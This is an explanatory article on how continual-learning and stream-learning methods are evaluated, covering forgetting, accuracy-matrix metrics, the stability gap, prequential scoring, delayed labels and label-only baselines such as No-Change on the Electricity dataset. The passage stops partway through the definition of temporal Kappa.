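# Evaluating continual and stream learning: whether reported gains hold across datasets

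## What is learning from a changing stream, and how are its methods compared?

In learning from a changing stream, examples arrive in sequence, their distribution shifts over time, and the model has to keep learning while people use it. Most machine learning instead trains a model once on a fixed set of examples and assumes that new cases will resemble them. Two research communities study learning from changing streams, under the names continual learning and stream learning. In both, a paper that proposes a new method usually includes a table in which the method beats earlier ones, but it is often hard to tell from the table whether the gain would hold on other data.

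iNaturalist, a website and app where people post photographs of wild plants and animals, offers an everyday example. It has a classifier that suggests which species a photograph shows, and the list of categories keeps growing. iNaturalist's *New computer vision model* announced a jump from almost 25,000 taxa (species and other biological groupings) to over 38,000. A later post, iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!*, put the count at 94,758, which was 1,389 more than in the version before.

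The photographs probably change too, as phone cameras improve and people join from new parts of the world. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022) measured that kind of shift in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, using photographs uploaded to the image-sharing site Flickr between 2004 and 2014. They sorted the photographs into successive periods and labelled some from each period with categories such as "computer" and "camera". A classifier trained on the earliest labelled period got 90% of that period's photographs right, and 82% of those from the last.

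The safe way to keep a model up to date is to retrain it on all the data, old and new, but this is slow. One of iNaturalist's earlier training runs, on 12 million photographs, took four and a half months. According to iNaturalist's *A new computer vision model including 4,717 new taxa*, a faster approach that starts from an already trained network later let the site plan monthly releases. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) notes that companies still often retrain whole networks from scratch, because the quicker alternative of training only on the new data does not work.

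### Forgetting, and the price of preventing it

Training changes a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the error on the current examples. If those examples are all new, nothing keeps the weights near the values that worked for the old ones. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the effects of many small weight changes on old knowledge would mostly cancel out. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and by Ratcliff (1990) showed that they do not. A network trained on one set of examples and then another quickly loses almost all of what it learned from the first. The same network can learn both sets when the examples are mixed, so the loss is not due to a lack of capacity.

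van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, put numbers on it with Split MNIST, a standard toy problem. MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits; the split version presents them as five tasks of two digits each. A task is a segment of a stream that the experimenter treats as one unit, and a task boundary is the point where one task ends and the next begins. A network that trained on all ten digits at once recognised 98.17% of test images. The same network, after training on the five pairs in turn, recognised 19.89%, which is roughly the score of a model that knows the last two digits and mistakes everything else for one of them.

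Freezing the weights would stop the forgetting, but the model would then learn nothing new. Researchers call this tension the stability-plasticity dilemma. Stability is the retention of old knowledge, plasticity is the ability to acquire new knowledge, and methods that improve one tend to reduce the other.

How much stability is useful depends on the data still to come. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) compares two idealised learners with equal computing budgets per step. One trains on a mixture of every task so far, while the other resets at each task boundary and trains only on the current task. They are judged by their average error on incoming data over their whole lives. The learner that retains old tasks starts each new one ahead. But if old tasks conflict with the current one, the old data keep pulling it away from the best solution, and the learner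 that resets catches up and overtakes it. If tasks then last longer than a critical duration, retention raises the average error. This argument covers only performance on incoming data. Where old abilities matter in themselves, as for a species classifier, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues accept training on everything as the right standard.

### Two communities

Continual learning research grew out of the forgetting problem. Its models are mostly deep networks, and its streams are mostly image datasets split into tasks. The network can usually pass over each task's data many times. After each task, the experimenter tests the network on held-out images from the tasks so far, and the main reported result is typically the average score across those tasks.

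Stream learning deals with data that arrive continuously, such as sensor readings, often as tables of measurements. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, list its working rules: the model sees each example once, spends very little time on it, keeps memory use far below the length of the stream, and can make a prediction at any moment. Small incremental models, especially decision trees and ensembles of them, fit these rules well. Methods are usually compared by prequential score, where the model predicts each example's label, then receives the true label and trains on the example. Forgetting old patterns lowers this score only if those patterns return later in the stream.

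Online continual learning falls between the two. The network receives a few examples at a time and cannot go back over the stream, but researchers still test it on everything it has seen so far.

### The families of methods

Sequential fine-tuning trains the model on each new task in turn, with no protection against forgetting. Continual-learning papers include it mainly as a lower bound.

Replay methods mix past examples, or imitations of them, into later training, so that each update has to suit both old and new data. Experience replay (ER) stores some of the past examples, while deep generative replay (DGR) trains a second network to produce the imitations.

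Regularisation adds a penalty for change to the training objective. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises movement of the weights that mattered most for old tasks, and learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the network's outputs. In symbols, EWC minimises

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_new is the error on the new data, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the previous task, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on that weight. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Someone has to choose it before training, which makes it a hyperparameter.

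Expansion methods add new parts to the network as the stream goes on. Dynamically Expandable Representation (DER, 2021) adds a new feature extractor for each task, freezes the old ones, and feeds the features from all of them to one classifier.

Other methods take a large network already trained on other data, freeze it, and train only a small classifier on the features it computes. Prompt methods also freeze the network, but they learn short vectors that enter it with each input and change its features.

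Adaptive ensembles, a standard method in stream learning, combine the votes of many incremental decision trees. When a drift detector, typically a statistical test on the model's recent errors, signals that the data have changed, the ensemble replaces outdated trees. Adaptive Random Forest is a well-known example.

Comparisons across these families can mislead when some methods start from a pretrained network. On CLEAR, Lin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on frozen features, updating it from an ordinary store of past examples, and it reached 89.4% accuracy on the next period's photographs. LwF, the best of the specialised methods that started from scratch, reached 78.8%. But the frozen features came from a larger network that had already trained on 700,000 unlabelled photographs, and much of the gap comes from that earlier training.

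### Kinds of change

Cossu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of drift. In virtual drift, new types of input appear but the old answers stay correct. In real drift, the correct answer changes for inputs the model has already seen. Continual-learning benchmarks consist almost entirely of virtual drift, where preventing forgetting makes sense.

Cossu and colleagues built streams with both kinds of drift from MNIST and ran methods from both communities on them. In the virtual-drift stream, new pairs of digits kept arriving, and the task was always to tell whether a digit was odd or even. They scored the models with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true labels and 0 for agreement at chance level. Averaged over all the data seen so far, ER scored 0.94, sequential fine-tuning 0.46 and Adaptive Random Forest 0.40. On the prequential score, sequential fine-tuning was slightly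 ahead of ER. In the real-drift stream, the digits stayed the same and the question changed, from "is it even?" to "is it greater than four?" and so on. Adaptive Random Forest had the best prequential score there, and ER did poorly because its stored examples were labelled for the previous question. Averaged over past questions, all four methods scored between 0.24 and 0.27, which is unsurprising because no single set of answers fits all the questions.

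Drift also differs in its timing. *Learning under Concept Drift*, a 2010 overview, illustrates abrupt drift with a news reader who suddenly needs articles on meat prices in New Zealand for a writing assignment. It also separates gradual drift from incremental drift, which earlier work had grouped together as gradual. In gradual drift, as *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025) defines it, examples of the old and new concepts are mixed for a while before the new one takes over. In incremental drift, the concept passes through intermediate states. In recurring drift, an old concept returns, as seasonal habits do, and a model that discarded it has to learn it again.

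Continual learning has a classification of its own, which van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias base on what the model must work out at test time. In task-incremental learning it knows which task an example belongs to, so for Split MNIST it might only have to choose between 0 and 1. In domain-incremental learning it does not know the task and has no need to, because every task has the same possible answers, such as odd and even. In class-incremental learning new classes keep arriving and the model must tell all of them apart. iNaturalist's problem is of this last kind. The scenario makes an enormous difference to the scores on Split MNIST (final accuracy in per cent, from van de Ven and colleagues):

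| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 84.32 | 60.13 | 19.89 |
| EWC | 99.06 | 63.03 | 20.64 |
| ER | 98.98 | 93.75 | 88.79 |
| DGR | 99.50 | 95.57 | 90.35 |
| Training on all tasks at once | 99.67 | 98.59 | 98.17 |

EWC goes from nearly perfect to useless even though the images stay the same. The paper's explanation is that a regularised network can learn to separate 2 from 3 while preserving its ability to separate 0 from 1, but it never compares a 1 with a 2. The task-incremental scores are also less impressive than they look, because five small separate networks, one per task, scored 99.57%, higher than EWC and slightly higher than DGR.

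### How a paper compares methods

*Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) clearly shows the usual steps of a comparison. The researchers use Split MNIST in the three scenarios, with the same network for all methods and four passes over each task. As baselines for comparison, they use sequential fine-tuning, a simple penalty on weight changes and plain replay. They compare these with EWC, LwF, DGR and five other published methods, and hold memory use equal for most of them. They choose hyperparameters by grid search, trying every combination from a list, and report the best setting. The metric is average accuracy over all tasks after the last one, as a mean of ten runs. For LwF, DGR and one other method, they copy the scores from a parallel study with the same model and training procedure. Papers usually print the best number in each column in bold.

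The choices made at each step of a comparison can change which method wins. Hsu and colleagues ran sequential fine-tuning with several optimisers, the rules that turn errors into weight updates. In the task-incremental scenario, fine-tuning scored 93.46% with the popular Adam optimiser and 97.98% with plain stochastic gradient descent. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) scored 97.70%, so a paper that used only the Adam baseline could have reported a gain of about four points for EWC, even though EWC scored slightly below the other baseline.

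Such differences help explain why, as van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias remark, so many methods can claim to be the state of the art at once. In stream learning, *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of over 100 studies, similarly describes an "illusion of progress" that arises when researchers demonstrate advances mainly by introducing new classifiers and reporting their accuracy.

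### Three senses in which a gain can survive

Suppose a new method wins on one benchmark. Someone who asks whether the gain survives elsewhere may mean any of three things.

A claim that a gain holds across datasets may mean that the same method comes out ahead on each one. In the class-incremental results of van de Ven and colleagues, DGR beat ER on Split MNIST by 90.35% to 88.79%. On Split CIFAR-100, which consists of small colour photographs of 100 kinds of object in ten tasks, DGR scored 9.67% and ER 37.57%. DGR was barely better there than sequential fine-tuning, which scored 7.71%, and van de Ven and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of generating complex images. ER's lead over A-GEM, a method that uses stored examples only to block harmful updates, did hold in all three scenarios on both datasets.

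Researchers who say that a gain holds across datasets may mean that it holds without retuning. To test this, the experimenter chooses hyperparameters on one dataset and scores the method on another with those settings fixed. This is closer to real use, where the stream runs only once and can't be replayed to compare settings. The test is harder for some methods than for others. Hsu and colleagues found a wide gap between the best and worst settings of EWC, and doubted that it could be tuned automatically in practice. A method that leads on every dataset when tuned separately for each can still lose its lead when the settings have to carry over.

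Or they may mean that the method does better on average over many datasets. A method can have the higher average and still lose on several datasets, and the result depends on which datasets are included and how the scores are averaged. Over the two datasets above, ER averages 63.2% and DGR 50.0%. Each wins on one of the two, though, and adding another dataset like Split MNIST would give DGR more wins.

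Researchers do not always make clear which of these they are claiming. Cabrera Martin and colleagues conclude from their survey that adaptive ensembles and meta-learning (training a model to adapt quickly) "consistently outperform" static models when several kinds of drift occur together. That may well be true on average. But they add that the field has no standardised benchmarks for validation across domains, and without them it is hard to check whether the ranking holds for different kinds of data.

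## What do the metrics measure, and when do they disagree?

Most continual-learning scores are computed from a matrix of accuracies. After each task, the experimenter tests the model on held-out data from every task. The entry R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i, so each column shows how accuracy on one task changes over the stream. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) sets out this matrix and several of the scores that papers still compute from it.

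Suppose two imaginary methods, A and B, each train on the same three tasks:

| After training on | A, task 1 | A, task 2 | A, task 3 | B, task 1 | B, task 2 | B, task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.95 | | | 0.75 | | |
| Task 2 | 0.70 | 0.95 | | 0.74 | 0.75 | |
| Task 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Method A learns each new task well but then forgets much of it, while Method B learns each task only moderately well but retains almost all of it.

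### Scores from the accuracy matrix

Final accuracy is the mean of the last row. With T tasks,

ACC = (1/T) Σⱼ R(T,j)

which gives 0.767 for A and 0.743 for B. Average incremental accuracy takes the mean of every row and then averages those means. A's row means are 0.950, 0.825 and 0.767, so it scores 0.847, while B scores 0.746. The names need care: *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) points out that some papers call final accuracy "last accuracy".

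Average incremental accuracy gives early tasks more weight because task 1 counts in every row, which lowers the scores of methods that start slowly. A method that scored 0.70 on task 1, then averaged 0.77 after task 2 and 0.78 after task 3, would beat both A and B on final accuracy. Its average incremental accuracy would be 0.75, far below A's.

Backward transfer compares each old task's final accuracy with its accuracy just after the model trained on it:

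BWT = (1/(T−1)) Σⱼ₍ⱼ<T₎ [R(T,j) − R(j,j)]

For A this is −0.275 and for B it is −0.015. A positive value means that later training improved performance on earlier tasks.

*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defines forgetting slightly differently, as the best accuracy the model reached on a task at any earlier boundary minus its final accuracy, averaged over the old tasks. In the example, every old task peaked right after training, so forgetting is backward transfer with the sign reversed (0.275 for A and 0.015 for B). The two scores differ in size when accuracy on a task rises after its own training and then falls. If accuracy on task 1 goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.5, forgetting is 0.3 but backward transfer is −0.2.

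Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helps on a task the model has not yet trained on:

FWT = (1/(T−1)) Σⱼ₍ⱼ≥₂₎ [R(j−1,j) − bⱼ]

where bⱼ is the accuracy of an untrained network on task j. This score needs the entries just above the diagonal, which the table leaves blank. It has little use in class-incremental learning, where a model has no way to name classes it has not met.

Papers also use these names for other formulas, so scores from different papers can be compared only after checking how each was computed. Lin and colleagues, in their work on the CLEAR photographs, compute backward transfer as the average of the entries below the diagonal, with nothing subtracted. By that definition A scores 0.683, B scores 0.737, and learning without forgetting (LwF) scores 79.6% on CLEAR, none of which can be compared with a −0.02 from a paper that uses the subtraction. *FreeMOCA*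 (2026), a paper on classifying malicious code, likewise defines forward transfer as an average of the entries above the diagonal. *Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images* (2024) measures forgetting on the first task alone, which gives 0.35 for A instead of 0.275.

### Why low forgetting can mean poor learning

A wins on final accuracy and B wins on forgetting. The reason is easy to see once the two scores are in one equation. Let LA, or learning accuracy, be the mean of the diagonal, which is the accuracy on each task right after training on it. Then the definitions above give

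ACC = LA + ((T−1)/T) · BWT

For A, this is 0.95 − 0.183 = 0.767. For B, it is 0.753 − 0.010 = 0.743. Forgetting is only the second term. A method can reduce it by learning less, and a model that never updates has zero forgetting.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's results include a real example. They trained on 20 tasks of handwritten digits, each with its own rotation and 1,000 examples that the model saw once. One baseline gave every task a separate small network with a twentieth of the hidden units. Its backward transfer was necessarily zero, and its final accuracy was 0.56. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) had a backward transfer of −0.19 and a final accuracy of 0.55. By the equation above, EWC had learned each task to about 0.73 on average, compared with 0.56 for the separate networks, before forgetting reduced its accuracy to about their level. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), the method the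 paper proposed, reached 0.86 with a backward transfer of +0.05. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommend comparing transfer scores only between models of similar final accuracy. This sensible rule would stop B from winning on forgetting alone.

Chaudhry and colleagues proposed a companion score, intransigence, for the failure to learn new tasks. It is a reference model's accuracy on the newest task minus the continual learner's, where the reference model is trained on all the data so far. If the reference model scored 0.96 on every new task, A's average intransigence would be 0.01 and B's about 0.21. Chaudhry and colleagues expect a stronger penalty on weight changes to lower forgetting but raise intransigence. Measuring intransigence requires training a reference model at every task boundary. Learning accuracy doesn't, and *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*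 (2026) reports it alongside the standard scores and the gain on each task from before to after training on it.

Another adjustment, relative forgetting, divides the accuracy lost on each task by the model's accuracy when it learned that task. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) uses it to compare tasks whose scores have different scales. Relative forgetting doesn't help here, because it is 29% for A and 2% for B, so B still looks far better.

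Forgetting still gives a hint about longer streams that final accuracy lacks. Suppose a fourth task arrives and both methods go on as before. Even if A's accuracy on old tasks stops falling at 0.60, its last row would be 0.60, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.95, an average of 0.725. B would average about 0.74, so adding one task would change which method wins on final accuracy.

### The stability gap

The accuracy matrix has one row per task boundary, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes between boundaries. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato noted that testing more often would add rows, up to one per training example. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested their models after every training update. With experience replay (ER), accuracy on old tasks fell sharply as soon as training on a new task began, then partly recovered before the next boundary. They called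 this drop and recovery the stability gap.

Average minimum accuracy is the mean, across old tasks, of the lowest accuracy the model had on each task at any test since learning it. On Split-MiniImagenet, which divides 100 classes of photographs into 20 tasks, experience replay (ER) had a final accuracy of 32.9% but an average minimum accuracy of 0.5%. At some point, then, its accuracy on almost every old task had fallen close to zero. The 0.5% came from testing after every update. Testing every 1,000 updates gave 3.6%, so scores from papers with different testing schedules are not comparable.

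The gap also grows when successive tasks differ more. De Lange and colleagues built three tasks from the same digits, rotating them by a fixed additional angle for each new task. When they raised that angle from 10 to 80 degrees, ER's final accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while its average minimum accuracy fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

De Lange and colleagues attribute the gap to protection against forgetting being weakest when it is most needed. At a task boundary, the network already fits its stored examples, so they produce almost no gradient, the signal that training uses to change the weights. The new examples produce a large gradient, so the first updates serve only the new task. As performance on the old tasks gets worse, the stored examples produce larger gradients and the network relearns those tasks. EWC and LwF have a similar weakness because their penalties are zero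 until the weights (EWC) or outputs (LwF) change, and De Lange and colleagues observed the gap in both methods. On Split MNIST, GEM had a larger gap than ER, even though it might have avoided the problem by checking the direction of each update against the stored examples rather than relying on the size of their gradient.

The stability gap can appear even when agents have full access to every earlier task, so storing too few old examples does not fully explain it. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026), agents learned to balance a pole in three tasks that differed only in how a matrix transformed the sensor readings, and each update drew equally on all tasks so far. Over 50 runs, all four learning algorithms still showed a sharp drop on old tasks after at least one boundary, followed by partial or complete recovery. The researchers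 also tested networks whose weights lay on a straight line between those before and after learning a new task. For two of the algorithms, average performance on the first task stayed high all along the line, so a path without the dip existed, but training did not follow it. For the other two, performance dropped sharply along the line as well. The researchers chose these very small control problems as a proof of concept.

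The optimiser matters in image classification as well. In *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025), plain stochastic gradient descent and Adam both averaged 98.0% accuracy on Split MNIST with 1,000 stored examples, but average minimum accuracy was 94.3% with stochastic gradient descent and 48.5% with Adam. On the paper's harder image datasets, the small store caused so much lasting forgetting that it masked the temporary drop in accuracy, so a researcher who looked only at those datasets could miss the difference.

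How much the gap matters depends on whether people use the model during training. If a company trains a copy and swaps it in when training is finished, its users never see the dip.

### Testing on the next period

Diagonal entries of the matrix have a different problem. The test images usually come from the same period as the training images, but a deployed model is used on later data. Lin and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on CLEAR, whose photographs fall into ten successive labelled periods with the same eleven categories throughout. They trained on 70% of each period's images, then tested on the other 30% and on images from the following period.

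In all 18 combinations of network and method, accuracy was 0.5 to 2.8 points higher on the same period than on the next. LwF, for example, scored 77.8% on the same period and 75.7% on the next. Among the methods that used pretrained features, A-GEM ranked first on the same period, with 91.9% to ER's 91.7%, and ER ranked first on the next, with 90.9% to A-GEM's 90.7%. These gaps are too small to show that either method is better, but the choice of test period can change which method ranks first.

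They propose to train on all of period i, test on all of period i+1, and only then add period i+1 to the training data. The resulting score, next-domain accuracy, is the average of the entries just above the diagonal:

(1/(N−1)) Σᵢ R(i,i+1)

where N is the number of periods. This protocol wastes no labels, since every image serves first for testing and later for training. In exchange the experimenter gives up measuring forgetting, because no held-out images from old periods remain. Lin and colleagues accept this on the ground that performance on outdated data may matter less than an accurate estimate of performance on current data.

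### Prequential accuracy and its averages

Prequential evaluation applies the same idea one example at a time. The model predicts each example's label before training on it, which produces a long series of ones and zeros. The experimenter has to decide how to average them.

The simplest metric is average accuracy over the whole stream, which responds very slowly to recent changes. Suppose a model gets 90% of the first 95,000 examples right, then the data change and it gets only 50% of the last 5,000 right. Its cumulative accuracy is 88%. A rival that was right 87% of the time throughout would score lower, although it is 37 points better at the end of the stream. Early mistakes also distort the average. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug et al., 2022) notes that prequential scores are pessimistic because they include the errors a model makes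 when it has barely trained.

A sliding window averages only the last W predictions. A fading factor f between 0 and 1 instead shrinks the weight of every old prediction a little at each step:

Pₜ = Σᵢ f^(t−i) cᵢ / Σᵢ f^(t−i)

where cᵢ is 1 if prediction i was right and 0 if not. Setting f to 1 gives back the cumulative average. In the example above, a window of 1,000 predictions or a fading factor of 0.995 would put the model at about 50% by the end of the stream. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2013), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, argue for prequential error with one of these forgetting mechanisms. In their experiments with drift, a standard change detector needed one of them to react quickly, and Gama et al. prefer fading because it is faster to compute and stores no past results.

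The experimenter still has to choose how long the metric's memory should be. A fading factor f gives a memory of roughly the last 1/(1−f) predictions. *Dynamic Ensemble Size Adjustment for Memory Constrained Mondrian Forest* (2022) uses 0.995, or about 200 predictions. *Mahalanobis Distance Metric Learning Algorithm for Instance-based Data Stream Classification* (2016) uses 0.999 (about 1,000 predictions) for streams without drift and 0.95 (about 20) for streams with drift.

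A metric that forgets old predictions quickly reacts fast to change but is noisy. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) shows that an average with fading factor f is about as precise as a plain average of (1+f)/(1−f) independent predictions. For f = 0.95 that is 39 predictions, so the score of a model with 80% true accuracy is typically off by about six points. Real predictions are often not independent, which makes the score noisier. On a stream of electricity-market records, with f = 0.98, the variance of the faded error was nine times what it would be if predictions were independent.

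Accuracy on a rare class can be undefined. If a class makes up 1% of the stream, a window of 100 examples contains none of it about 37% of the time, and the model's accuracy on that class is then zero divided by zero. Prati and de Faria warn that standard software often reports this as 0, which looks like a sudden failure. Prequential accuracy can also overstate a model's performance when neighbouring examples tend to share a label, as the next section discusses.

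### Late and missing labels

Prequential scoring assumes that the true label arrives right after the prediction. But a bank may learn only weeks later that a payment was fraudulent, and it never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid a loan. Scoring only the cases with known labels gives misleading results when the model's own decisions determine which labels arrive.

Prati and de Faria tested how missing labels affect recall, the share of actual frauds that a model flags. Using 284,807 real card payments, they simulated a bank that learns the outcome of every payment its model approves but only a tenth of those it flags. Recall calculated from the known labels alone was 43 points too low, because those labels included every fraud the model missed but left out most of those it caught.

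Their framework fills each gap with a provisional label, based on the model's predicted probabilities adjusted to match the observed frequencies, and replaces it when the true label arrives. On the card payments, this cut the recall error to one point when the available labels arrived without delay, but recall was still 14 points too low when they arrived late. On a stream of network-intrusion records, the method corrected recall but left precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, about nine points too low.

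In a simulated stream where every label eventually arrived, but later for one class than for the other, the uncorrected recall was almost exactly right and the correction made it about five points worse. Prati and de Faria trace the remaining error to mismatches between the provisional probabilities and reality. The correction therefore makes most sense where decisions prevent some labels from being observed, and even there it needs checking against a random sample of audited cases.

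In the same paper, Prati and de Faria simulated learners on a stream where 30% of cases are positive and all labels arrive without delay. One learner catches 90% of positives and correctly clears 70% of negatives. Another catches 65% of positives and clears 95% of negatives. They call one learner better at a given moment only if it is at least as good on both rates and strictly better on one. Over 100 runs, neither of these two learners was better than the other in 98.8% of the windows.

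A single score can still rank the two learners. With these rates, overall accuracy is 76% for one and 86% for the cautious one, while balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 80% for both. If more than half of the cases were positive, the ranking by accuracy would reverse, even though neither learner had changed. The 98.8% is unsurprising because the researchers gave each learner an advantage on one of the rates. Their strict criterion can also miss a real advantage. A third learner was better than the 90%-and-70% one on both rates by construction, but the faded estimates put it ahead on both in only 60.7% of windows, because a memory of about 50 predictions left too much noise.

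F1, a popular score that combines precision and recall, can change even when the classifier does not. In another simulation, Prati and de Faria kept the classifier's error rates fixed and lowered the share of positives from 50% to 5%, and F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.36. In a stream-learning paper, readers could easily mistake a drop like that for drift that a method failed to handle.

### Which metric fits which use?

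Whether A or B is the better choice depends on how often people will need each task, but final accuracy counts all tasks equally. B is better on task 1 by 0.13, while A is better on tasks 2 and 3 by 0.01 and 0.19. If tasks 2 and 3 are equally common, B is the better choice when task 1 makes up more than about 43% of use. For a species classifier like iNaturalist's, a sensible evaluation would weight each species by how often people photograph it, and would report newly added species separately because a method like B would do badly on them.

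Minimum accuracy also matters for a robot that keeps acting while it learns, since a short collapse on an old skill could do real damage. The experimenter should fix the testing frequency in advance and use the same one for every method.

For fraud detection or demand forecasting, where current data matter most, a windowed or faded prequential score fits best. If the operator retrains once a month, testing on the next month's data is closer to practice. In both cases a plot over time is more useful than one number, because it shows whether a method is ahead throughout or only before a particular drift. Where one kind of error is worse than the other, the plot should show recall and the share of negatives correctly classified as separate lines.

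Forgetting scores make sense only under virtual drift. Under real drift, high accuracy in the lower left of the matrix means the model still gives outdated answers. Cossu and colleagues note that access to old knowledge is still useful in case an earlier concept returns. A prequential score on a stream with recurring drift measures whether keeping that knowledge helps.

Most benchmark papers do not target one particular use, so they could print the whole accuracy matrix, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato did in an appendix. For ten tasks, the 55 numbers per method on and below the diagonal are enough for readers to compute whichever boundary score suits their problem.

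## Can a predictor that ignores the inputs score well?

In prequential scoring, a model has usually just seen the true label of one example when it predicts the next. On many streams, that last label is a strong clue. For example, a storm delays many flights in a row, and a network attack produces a long run of suspicious connections. Such labels have temporal dependence, meaning that knowing the earlier labels changes the probabilities of the next one.

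Two baselines use only labels. Majority-Class predicts the most common class, either in the whole stream so far or in a recent window. No-Change, which some papers call the Persistent classifier, repeats the last label. *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* (Bifet, Read and colleagues, 2013) compares it to a forecast that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's.

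If labels are independent of each other, No-Change is right with probability Σᵢ P(i)², where P(i) is the share of class i. This is never better than Majority-Class. With temporal dependence, the probability becomes

p_nc = Σᵢ P(i) P(i|i)

where P(i|i) is the probability that class i follows itself. On a stream with two classes, No-Change overtakes Majority-Class once the rarer class follows itself more than half the time. Bifet and colleagues worked out both accuracies for four popular streams, and Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, give them for Forest Covertype:

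| Stream | What the model predicts | Majority-Class (%) | No-Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Price up or down | 58 | 85 |
| Airlines | Flight delayed or not | 55 | 58 |
| KDD99 | Kind of network connection | 60 | 99 |
| Forest Covertype | Kind of forest on a plot of land | 49 | 95 |
| Ozone | High-ozone day or not | 97 | 94 |

Forest Covertype has no time order. Its rows probably follow the position of the plots, and neighbouring plots tend to have the same trees. In Poker-hand, another popular stream, each example is a hand of cards that has no bearing on the next. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, found that No-Change scores 43% on the original file, as expected for independent labels, but 75% on the version distributed with MOA, a widely used software package for stream learning. Someone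 had reordered the rows, and Souza and colleagues could not find out why.

### The Electricity dataset

The Electricity dataset holds 45,312 half-hourly records from the power market of New South Wales, Australia, between 1996 and 1998. Each record is labeled UP if the price is above its average over the previous 24 hours and DOWN otherwise. A price above or below that average usually stays there for a while, so UP follows UP 83% of the time and DOWN follows DOWN 87% of the time. DOWN makes up 58% of the labels, so No-Change, which predicts the previous label, has an accuracy of 0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.83, or about 85%. If the labels were independent, it would get 51%.

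Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, pointed this out after researchers had used the dataset in more than 40 experiments on concept drift. Bifet and colleagues then collected the published accuracies of 16 new stream classifiers. Only six were above No-Change's 85.3%, and the highest, 89.6%, came from a subset of the data. The rest ranged from 68.9% to 84.8%. A researcher could have reported that a method with 81% accuracy beat one with 77%, even though both were less accurate than No-Change, which ignores demand, time of day and every other input.

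Published scores may come from different experimental set-ups, so Žliobaitė also ran eleven stream classifiers in the same software. Two of them beat No-Change: Leveraging Bagging, an adaptive ensemble of trees (88.6%), and an adaptive option tree (86.7%). Majority-Class scored 57.5%, so all eleven would have looked good in a paper that included only that baseline.

### Why false alarms raise accuracy

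When a drift detector raises an alarm, many adaptive classifiers discard what they have learned and start again on recent data. Researchers often judge a detector by whether it makes the classifier more accurate. For example, in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012) found that drift detection significantly improved both classifiers they tried on Electricity. They noted that their model ignored possible autocorrelation, the tendency of values close in time to be similar.

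Žliobaitė showed why that inference is unsafe, using a detector that ignores the data and raises an alarm after each example with a fixed probability ρ. The classifier predicts the most common label since the last alarm. If ρ is 0, the classifier is Majority-Class and scores 58%. If ρ is 1, it uses only the last label, so it is No-Change and scores 85%. Between these values, accuracy rises with the number of alarms.

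The effect also appears with a classifier that uses the inputs. Žliobaitė and colleagues restarted naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, at random times at least 30 examples apart, as if a drift detector had raised an alarm. They tested it on three versions of Electricity and Forest Covertype. On the original data, accuracy rose with the number of random alarms, and frequent random alarms clearly beat a real drift detector. The second version kept the order of the labels but shuffled the inputs within each class, so that the inputs of a class no longer changed over time. On that version of Electricity, the real detector found no drift, but random alarms still raised accuracy. The third version shuffled everything, and random alarms lowered accuracy because each restart discarded useful training data.

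Temporal dependence can also cause false alarms, because most detectors use a statistical test that assumes a classifier's errors are independent. Žliobaitė and colleagues proved that on a persistent two-class stream this assumption holds only in special cases, such as when the classifier errs equally often on both classes. They add that the violation seemed to matter little in practice when the test used 50 or more observations.

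### Kappa and temporal Kappa

The Kappa statistic corrects accuracy for agreement by chance. If p is the classifier's accuracy,

κ = (p − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

where p_c is the accuracy of a random guesser that predicts each class as often as the classifier does. This guesser knows how common the classes are but nothing about their order, so κ does not expose the problem with Electricity. Bifet and colleagues therefore proposed putting No-Change in its place:

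κ_t = (p − p_nc) / (1 − p_nc)

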